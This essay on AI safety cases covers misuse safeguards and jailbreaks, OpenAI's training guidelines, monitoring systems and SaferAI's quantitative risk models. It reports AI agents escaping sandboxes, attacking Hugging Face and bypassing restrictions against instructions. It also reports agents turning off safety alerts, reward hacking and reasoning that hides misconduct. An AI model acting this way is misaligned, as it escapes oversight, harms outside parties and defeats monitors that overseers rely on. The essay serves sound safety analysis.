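The imaginary developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, with permission to search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker would. If the uplift model predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer must correct the problem within a month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

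A simulation tests whether responding within a month is fast enough. Simulated novices begin their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears that works on any request and makes the safeguards completely ineffective. With the example's numbers, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because novices still need a long time to finish even with unrestricted help. A developer that responds within one month would therefore act in time. But a month would be much too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

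The finished argument contains a conditional claim that the assistant will not exceed the risk threshold through the kind of misuse studied if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies. A separate claim is that the safeguards will stay in place, and the evidence for it is much thinner. It consists of the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release, which would at least show whether they can keep to the one-month limit. Their evidence doesn't cover the possibility that the developer will run the model without some of its safeguards, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

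### OpenAI's guidelines for training

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company. The misuse example would not have covered this, because there was no malicious user and OpenAI hadn't released one of the models. A developer that wants to prevent such accidents needs a safety case for training and testing as well as for release.

OpenAI published a first outline of a safety case for training on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is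 hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's technical guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developer intends. OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding models for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in an unintended way, such as by tampering with the test. It wants them to check training tasks for loopholes, both by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that try to exploit them. It also wants them to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to stop the process if the rate exceeds a set level.

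One of the alignment guidelines is meant to protect monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI recommends not showing it to the automated graders that assign rewards. If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop it, which OpenAI had observed in earlier research.

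For containment, OpenAI recommends using versions of the model from the training run itself to repeatedly attack the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the model runs) and every service the model could reach. It also recommends that developers keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. For monitoring, the company wants a live system that misses few misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause a run automatically.

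According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review the safety case, each of whom should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should answer for the safety case and for how any incident is handled, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

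Most of these guidelines describe good practice rather than the kind of outcome that Buhl and colleagues want as an objective, so a developer that follows them has not shown how much risk remains. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, and leave out the use of the finished model by employees or customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the measures would suffice, but thought that implementing them fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was.

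### Different safeguards at different stages

OpenAI described those later stages on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and a model needs a safety review before it advances to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company says its new requirements slow releases, and it had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

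OpenAI uses several layers of protection at every stage, so that one can fail without causing a disaster, but how much it relies on each layer varies by stage. During research it can't yet be sure that a model is aligned, so it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models in sandboxes inside virtual machines, on a cluster cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

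Once a model is in use, OpenAI relies less on isolating it and more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. Employees can give an internally deployed model access to the internet and to the company's messages and code, because it would be of little use to them otherwise. Monitors check for attempts to get past security limits or send confidential data outside the company.

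The evidence also has to change as the model gets more access. A developer can argue that a sealed research environment is safe mainly from feasibility evidence, by showing that a red team tried hard to get out and failed. Once the model has legitimate access to the internet, the argument depends more on predicting how the model will behave. Success at one stage therefore gives limited assurance about the next. A review that only confirmed that the sandbox held would not be a good reason to give the model access to the company's code.

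### Failures that the tests had missed

OpenAI had already learned that changing the model can matter a lot. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but the task's public instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the public instructions, and spent about an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

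Earlier models had soon given up when they met the same restrictions, which made the sandbox seem more effective than it was. Any containment test measures a particular model against a particular barrier, so the developer can't assume the result will hold for a more persistent model. In other cases, a series of steps that each looked acceptable led to an outcome that nobody would have approved, so safeguards that judged one action at a time could miss it.

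OpenAI withdrew access to the model and made new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments and failed, so the severity judgement depends heavily on who does the grading.

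OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to withdraw the model. This policy is sensible, but it means some evidence of safety becomes available only after people have begun to take the risk.

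### The Hugging Face incident

The next day, OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. The breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. Similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage.

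The attack began during an evaluation of the models' cyber capabilities. OpenAI's technical report, published in August alongside an outside investigation, describes the test environment as isolated from the internet and the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' actual capabilities. Agents running on an unreleased research model, and to a lesser extent on GPT-5.6 Sol, got past the isolation, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then attacked Hugging Face. They were trying to solve the evaluation and reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's database.

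In May, agents had already used an internal software service in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. In a safety case for the test environment, each event would have been a defeater for the claim that the agents were isolated. A reviewer who knew of these events would have had good reason to stop the tests until someone re-examined the claim.

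The incident also shows how a feasibility claim can be true and still give people no protection. According to OpenAI's report, the safeguards it used in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. But OpenAI wasn't using those safeguards in the evaluation, and its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active there either.

Evaluators have a reason to switch off refusals and blocks during capability tests, because a model that refuses to attack anything, or is blocked from doing so, will score badly however skilled it is. They could keep running a monitor that only watches, because it doesn't change what the model can do. The measurement would still be fair, except in any test they stopped because of what the monitor showed. Capability testing is when a model is most likely to use its dangerous skills in earnest, so the test itself needs a safety case.

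In response, OpenAI stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and assessed each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered. Staff were expected to pause a model's work if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

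On 20 September another model escaped during training by finding a gap in the network isolation, and it gained limited access to the internet. Isolation had failed again after weeks of hardening, but a second safeguard worked. This time the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

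### Replaying the escape with monitors on

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the company's new monitoring system and a test of it. Lightweight classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second AI model examines whatever they flag, and if it also flags it, an investigating agent reviews the full history. In sensitive work, another automated check compares that history with network records before the system alerts a person.

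OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July with these monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents before they reached any outside service, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

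The replay is good feasibility evidence because it shows that monitors can recognise an attack of this kind from its traces, and early enough to matter, which someone could reasonably have doubted before. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* that the company had published no independent validation.

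The replay doesn't show what share of new escapes the monitors would catch. OpenAI expanded the system after the July incident and knew exactly what had happened in it, so even a mediocre monitor would probably have passed. For example, an evaluator might start with even odds between a good monitor that catches 95% of new escapes and a poor one that catches 30%. If the good monitor has a 99% chance of passing the replay and the poor one 90%, because the designers had already studied the incident, then by Bayes' rule a pass should raise the evaluator's confidence that the monitor is good from 50% to only about 52%. If the designers had never seen the incident, a pass should raise it to about 76%.

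A monitor could also pass by raising the alarm about everything, so a reviewer needs to know how often it gives false alarms on ordinary work. Diario TI reports that because of false alarms, OpenAI can't keep round-the-clock alerts on for all its work. Only alerts about frontier training go out at any hour. Alerts about other traffic are limited to working hours, and they are off for employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. An alert raised after 30 minutes is much less useful if it arrives on a Friday night and nobody sees it until Monday.

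The recorded agents also couldn't react to the monitors. Agents in a live system might notice that someone had interrupted their work and try another approach, or might leave different traces from the start. The replay measured the time to an alert, and OpenAI inferred the rest, including that staff would have understood the alert and acted on it correctly.

The September escape is better evidence in one respect, because the monitors caught it even though it was new to them. But OpenAI is more likely to learn of an escape that its monitors catch than of one they miss, so a list of known incidents will tend to make the monitors look more effective than they are. Testing them on attacks that their designers haven't seen would help, as would checking a random sample of the activity they let through. OpenAI does some of this by sending the next layer 5% of the traffic that its first classifiers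 don't flag. That can reveal what the classifiers miss, but only if the next layer recognises it. The company also tests its monitors on simulated attacks, but its October account gave no detection rates.

Even a well-measured detection rate holds only while the monitors are running and someone responds to their alerts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts for a monitoring system. The company had no satisfying explanation, and at the end of that month it was still working on a safeguard that would automatically pause a model if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

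## Estimating the risk itself

A direct risk estimate needs values for how long a safeguard holds out, how many people will attack it, and how much damage they would do if they got through. A red team can measure the first, but not the other two. Some values come from tests and some from crime statistics, but many come from expert judgement.

### Actors, attempts, success and harm

Risk analysts start with a hazard, which is a source of possible harm. For an AI system, the hazard might be an ability, such as finding flaws in software, or a tendency, such as ignoring the limits of a task. Analysts then write scenarios for how the hazard could lead to harm and estimate the risk from each.

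Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way of doing this that they developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. For each scenario, they multiply how often something sets off the chain of events, the chance that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. The expected harm per year is then:

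R = Σ (N × A × P × D)

Here *N* is the number of attackers in a scenario, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average harm from a successful attempt. Σ sums the results over all scenarios. The uplift model in the misuse example has the same structure, except that its *a* stands for *N* × *A* and a curve over time replaces the single value of *P*.

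Most attacks take several steps, so *P* is usually the product of the steps' probabilities. Analysts estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Four steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 41%. Alternative routes raise the overall chance. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

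As in the misuse example, the risk that an AI model adds is the difference between *R* with the model and *R* without it. The model may change any of the four factors. It might make each attempt more likely to succeed, but it might also let a gang make more attempts, bring in people who would not otherwise have tried, or help attackers go after richer victims.

The estimate needs some adjustment for accidents. An escape like the one at OpenAI in July has no human attackers, so *N* could be the number of agents and *A* the number of tasks each agent works on. There is also nothing to subtract, because without the model nothing could escape.

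Adding up risk across scenarios can count the same damage twice, for example if one scenario covers criminals who sell stolen passwords and another covers the gangs who buy them. More often, scenarios will be missing. Murray and colleagues found that standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks alone, and they had to leave out most of them. They also admit that their selection favours kinds of attack that have happened before.

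### When attackers adapt

An invented example shows how the formula works and why feasibility evidence can't replace it. Suppose people use a model in 100 attempts a year at some kind of attack, and the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 1.4%. The expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.4 a year, an increase of 0.4.

The developer now adds a safeguard that stops 90% of the attackers from getting the model's help. Those attackers carry on without it and still have a 1% chance of success. The model raises the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points only for the other ten attempts, so it adds 0.04 successes a year.

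After release, attackers tell one another what works, and the safeguard stops only 45% of attempts. The model then helps with 55 attempts and adds 0.22 successes a year. The feasibility finding is unchanged, because the safeguard did stop 90% of attempts under test conditions, but the risk is five and a half times as high.

Suppose the developer had set a limit of 0.1 extra successes a year. The safeguard would have to stop at least 75% of assisted attempts to meet it. If the safeguard stops 90%, the risk is well within the limit, but if it stops only 45%, the risk is more than double the limit.

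The number of attempts can matter just as much. If the unprotected model also led people to make 50 extra attempts, it would add 1.1 successes a year instead of 0.4. A test that measured only how much the model helps each attacker would miss the 0.7 successes from the extra attempts, which are most of the added risk.

### The cost of a ransomware gang

SaferAI has tried the method on real crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. In the most fully developed model, a gang of about ten people breaks into a medium-sized company through a known flaw in its internet-facing software, steals the company's data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom.

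They first estimated the yearly harm from such gangs without AI:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Each input is estimated in several steps. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues began with a rough total of 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those went after medium-sized companies. They then assumed that 40% of the remaining 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. If each of the four shares were 50% too high, the final count would be about five times too high. Their own range is 1 to 40 gangs.

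The number of attempts was harder to estimate because criminals don't publish their failures. Murray and colleagues made three estimates. The first, based on how much work ten people can do, was 150 attempts a year. For the second, they assumed that a gang succeeds about 35 times a year and that one attempt in ten works, which gave 350. The third, based on how often a gang needs a ransom to stay in business, was 400. They settled on 200. But at a 6.4% chance of success, 200 attempts would produce only about 13 successes a year, just over a third of the 35 assumed in the second estimate.

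They also checked the result against outside data. If every criminal in the trade earned as much as the members of these gangs, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are fairly close, which makes it less likely that the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten or more. However, the check covers only ransoms, and most of the $102 million is victims' recovery costs.

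### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Crime statistics can't show what will happen when the gang has a better AI model. SaferAI fills this gap with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements from specialists. In SaferAI's version, each expert makes an estimate alone, then discusses it with the others and revises it. The organisers average the final estimates without requiring the experts to agree.

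*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study in which experts estimated a criminal group's chance of success at one step in an attack on a large company, creating and using malware. The organisers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, then showed them five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

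The experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

The final sample was only five experts. Twenty received invitations, seven stayed for the whole two-hour workshop, and the organisers dropped two of those for misunderstanding the question. One person changed their answer for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

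The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed even though everyone had seen the same information about the model. For the second-hardest task, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other. The group with the higher estimates thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such problems would help them a lot. The other group thought that the exercises were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems. A more accurate benchmark score would not have settled this disagreement. Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of the same kind wouldn't help, and recommended tests that measure the steps of an attack more directly.

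For the later study of nine attacks, SaferAI asked nine human experts for estimates on the ransomware scenario. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a range and a rationale for each. Because of this workload, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different cybersecurity specialists for the other eight scenarios. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison.

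A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. A computer drew a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many thousands of times to produce a range of totals. The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware gangs with the best AI available in October 2025 and no safeguards in their way.

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
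|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million |
| Total harm per year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The high estimate of the total is about 200 times the low one. (The most likely values don't multiply to the most likely total because the distributions are skewed.) Murray and colleagues found that all the factors contributed to the width of this range to a similar degree, so better data on any one would narrow it only modestly.

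The true uncertainty is probably even wider. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and they gave much lower estimates for quantities such as the number of gangs. With the human experts' estimates, the increase in total risk from AI could be more than ten times as large.

Oddly, in two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers had AI. The simulated experts said this was because the tools of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down. But they had also given narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

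Comparisons between levels of AI are more reliable than the totals. For a model that could solve every task in the benchmarks, the most likely harm in the ransomware scenario was $196 million a year, nearly double the figure for the models of October 2025. If both estimates use the same count of gangs, an error in that count affects both and changes their ratio little. Murray and colleagues think their results can help set priorities, but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

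### Bands and limits

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a less precise alternative. It builds on probabilistic risk assessment, a method that became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power. Nuclear engineers use it to trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and to work out how likely each sequence is. They can do this because a plant's pumps, valves and breakers have known failure rates.

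An AI model has no such parts. It may also fail in ways its designers never thought of, and its behaviour can change with further training. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They therefore change the method in three ways. Assessors search for hazards systematically by reviewing the model's abilities, knowledge and the tools it can access. They trace the paths from each hazard to harm in society, working forwards from the model and backwards from the harm. They break uncertain scenarios into smaller parts and record the assumptions behind every estimate.

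The assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten. The results go into a report card for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities make little sense for events with no history.

Murray and colleagues give the framework's suggested formula for likelihood, which multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do. An inability argument is meant to show that the first factor is close to zero. Once tests show that a model has the capability, that factor is one and the estimate depends only on the other two, for which capability tests provide much less evidence.

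Bands reflect how little assessors know better than single numbers do, but they can hide differences that matter. Risks of 0.12 and 0.66 successes a year could fall in the same band, although they differ by a factor of five and a half, as do the two safeguard results in the invented example. Someone still has to choose the band, and for a new kind of harm that takes the same sort of judgement as choosing a number.

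An estimate in either form is useful for a decision only if there is something to compare it with. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler and colleagues distinguish between using a risk threshold directly in a decision and using it indirectly, for example to help a company set a capability threshold.

SaferAI's method includes a procedure for direct use, in which the analyst works out what share of the total risk a modelled scenario represents and gives it the same share of the overall limit. They then calculate how effective the safeguards must be to keep the scenario's risk within that share, and compare this with how effective the safeguards are. The 75% figure in the invented example came from this kind of calculation.

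When estimates range as widely as those for ransomware, the threshold also needs to include a required level of confidence. If the limit were $500 million a year, the most likely estimate of $103 million would be well below it, but the high estimate of $1.75 billion would be more than three times the limit. The same evidence would be enough if the developer only had to show that the risk is probably acceptable, but not if the developer had to show it with 95% confidence.

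### What a clean test record can prove

Tests can replace some of the guesses, but they work badly for rare events. Suppose that evaluators run *n* independent tests of a safeguard and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the evaluators can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For more than a few dozen tests, it is very close to:

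p = 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, evaluators can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. If a service receives a million dangerous requests a month, that limit still allows up to 10,000 failures. To lower it to one in a million, evaluators would need three million tests without a failure.

Other industries have the same problem. Murray and colleagues note that American civil aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To confirm this from flying alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

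The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Ten requests with 30 rewordings each may count as only ten tests, just as DeepMind's nine configuration-file tests may count as one.

The tests must also resemble real use. Attackers repeat the requests that work, so a weakness that affects one request in 10,000 during testing could affect most harmful requests a month after release.

Analysts can demonstrate lower failure rates by breaking a system into layers and testing each one. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. Evaluators could show that each safeguard's failure rate is at most 1% with 900 tests in total, whereas testing the combination directly would take three million. But this method depends heavily on independence. If a single cause, such as an agent gaining control of the computer that runs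 all three safeguards, defeats them together once in 1,000 attempts, the overall failure rate is about one in 1,000. Testing one layer at a time would probably never reveal this shared cause.

The same rule applies to the historical record. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on their frequency. Ten years without an attack would show only that the average is probably below 0.3 attacks a year, or about one every three years. Most of those years also passed before anyone had a capable AI model to help.

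The average harm per attack can also depend on rare events. Suppose that 99 attacks out of 100 cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an analyst who looks at 50 past attacks has a 61% chance of seeing no $1 billion attacks and concluding that the average is $1 million. SaferAI's experts gave ranges for the average harm rather than for the worst case. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably underestimates the total when a few disasters account for most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

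### Novices in a laboratory

Experiments with people can provide better evidence for one part of the formula, the chance of success with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. AI models were already beating experts on written biology tests, and the researchers wanted to know whether this ability would help beginners do laboratory work by hand.

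From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Together, their tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

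Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The participants with AI did better on some other measures. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After seeing the results, they combined the data from all the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

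That estimate is close to the rise from 1% to 1.4% in the invented example. If the trial's ratio applied there, the model would add about 0.4 successes a year across the 100 attempts, with a range from 0.26 fewer to 1.6 more. A standard trial with the same 6.6% baseline would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to distinguish a proportional rise of this size from no effect.

The trial still makes a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, unlikely for those models and that kind of beginner. It also gives a reason not to infer risk directly from benchmark scores. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

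Hong and colleagues came closer to measuring risk than a benchmark does, because they observed people using the models for real laboratory work. But they measured only *P*, and they used a stand-in task. The participants were mostly undergraduates, who had eight weeks and did not intend any harm. A determined attacker could take longer, get help from other people or give up sooner. The trial also provides no information about how many such attackers there are, how much harm one would cause, or how well the classifiers missing from the trial would have stopped them.

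The trial was also half a year old when its results came out in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since. A newer model might make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back, so the trial can't show that the models of late 2026 give novices little help. SaferAI chose benchmarks over trials partly because anyone can run a benchmark on a new model in a few days. However, experts must then guess what the score means for a person at a laboratory bench.

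### False precision

A sceptic could say that this only makes guesses look like measurements. The $102 million figure for ransomware is given to three digits, but it depends on a count of gangs that could be from 1 to 40. Most published estimates of how AI changes these risks come from an AI model playing the part of an expert. A board or minister who sees a number may forget the range around it. A developer who wants to release a model can also lower the estimated risk by making several inputs slightly more optimistic, and no outsider could prove any of them wrong.

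Murray and colleagues reply that a verdict without numbers depends on the same guesses. A developer who says that a model does not "significantly" increase the risk of an attack must have some idea of how many attackers there are and how much the model would help them. Leaving out the numbers makes these guesses harder to see and correct. If an analyst predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some crime by ten and the damage stays flat, the prediction is clearly wrong, but a prediction of a "significant" increase could be defended after almost any result.

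Numerical estimates also make disagreements easier to see. In the malware pilot, one group estimated that a strong model would cause a rise from 25% to 33%, while the other estimated a rise to nearly 60%. Without numbers, both groups might have agreed that the model would be "of some help" to criminals.

Reviewers can sometimes catch bad estimates too. SaferAI asked a cybersecurity expert to check 12 probabilities, three of which it had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of data.

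The reply is a convincing argument for writing the guesses down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to act on. Experience is also much more likely to correct guesses about ransomware, with thousands of attacks a year, than guesses about a catastrophe that has never happened. If a developer puts the chance of such a catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year and the true figure is one in 100, decades will probably pass without one, just as they would if the estimate were right.

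The closer a risk estimate is to the limit, the more accurate it needs to be. If even the pessimistic end of the range is below the limit, the developer can accept a lot of error in the inputs. If the limit falls inside the range, a reviewer can ask which inputs would have to change to reverse the decision, and how anyone would notice those changes. In the invented example, the decision changes when the safeguard stops fewer than 75% of assisted attempts, and the developer can keep testing the safeguard against that threshold after release.

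## Joining the evidence into a verdict

A developer with capability tests, red-team results and a risk estimate still has to show that this evidence, taken together, justifies releasing the model. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Outside reviewers later applied the same method to Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming.

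### Claims, arguments and evidence

Assurance 2.0 uses a notation called claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, and evidence is data. An argument connects evidence to a claim, or one claim to another. The case is drawn as an upside-down tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the tips of the branches.

The cyber template relies on developers to notice new kinds of attack after release and take the model offline. Barrett and colleagues turned this into a claim that the developer would need at most seven days to do both. They split it into three smaller claims, about how quickly the developer could detect the attack, revise the safety case and carry out an emergency shutdown. Even if all three are true, delays between stages could push the total past seven days. The notation therefore requires a side-claim, in this case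 that each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends.

The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful rehearsal, but the claim also needs a side-claim that the rehearsal was like a real emergency. A rehearsal can show that the company is able to shut the model down in time, but not that it will do so when the model is earning money and nobody is sure how serious the attack is.

Another step replaces an uncheckable claim with a checkable one. The developer wants to say that a new kind of attack using AI would do less than $1 billion of damage in seven days. It argues instead that no new kind of attack has ever done more than that in the seven days after its detection. The developer must also explain, in a side-claim, why attacks with AI would be no worse than past attacks without it. Barrett and colleagues invented these details to illustrate the method, and they admit that the argument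 is incomplete, for example because it counts only financial harm.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater can attack a case in three places. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a shutdown that took ten days. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as a mistake in timing the rehearsal. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim. For example, if staff knew about the rehearsal a week in advance, their good performance is weak evidence of how they would perform without warning.

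In the first of Assurance 2.0's three stages, the developer builds the positive case, in which every claim must follow logically from the claims below it. The evidence at the bottom must also have enough weight, which depends on how much it changes a reviewer's confidence in a claim. If a reviewer was 90% sure of a claim before a test and is 92% sure afterwards, the test has contributed very little, even though the final confidence is high.

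In the second stage, people search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. If nobody can resolve a serious doubt, that claim and every claim above it, including the top one, count as unsupported. The developer then has to change the system or the argument, since adding evidence elsewhere in the tree isn't enough.

Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue towards the answer they want, and propose using opponents to correct for this, as a court does with prosecution and defence. Members of the team would attack their own case first, followed by colleagues who didn't work on it, then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose external reviewers discovered that it could launch by accident. One person involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

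In the third stage, someone has to assess the risk that each residual doubt creates and explicitly accept it. Barrett and colleagues found that this assessment can be impossible in the cyber case. The template handles unknown attacks by monitoring for them. If a reviewer doubts that the monitoring is quick enough, the developer must estimate the harm from attacks that the monitoring would detect too late, but by definition nobody knows what those attacks are. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases, which is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

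### Five claims at 95%

Suppose that a top claim needs five sub-claims, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the confidence in the top claim is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If they aren't independent, the developer can add up the doubts instead. Each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't be more than 25%:

P(all five true) ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

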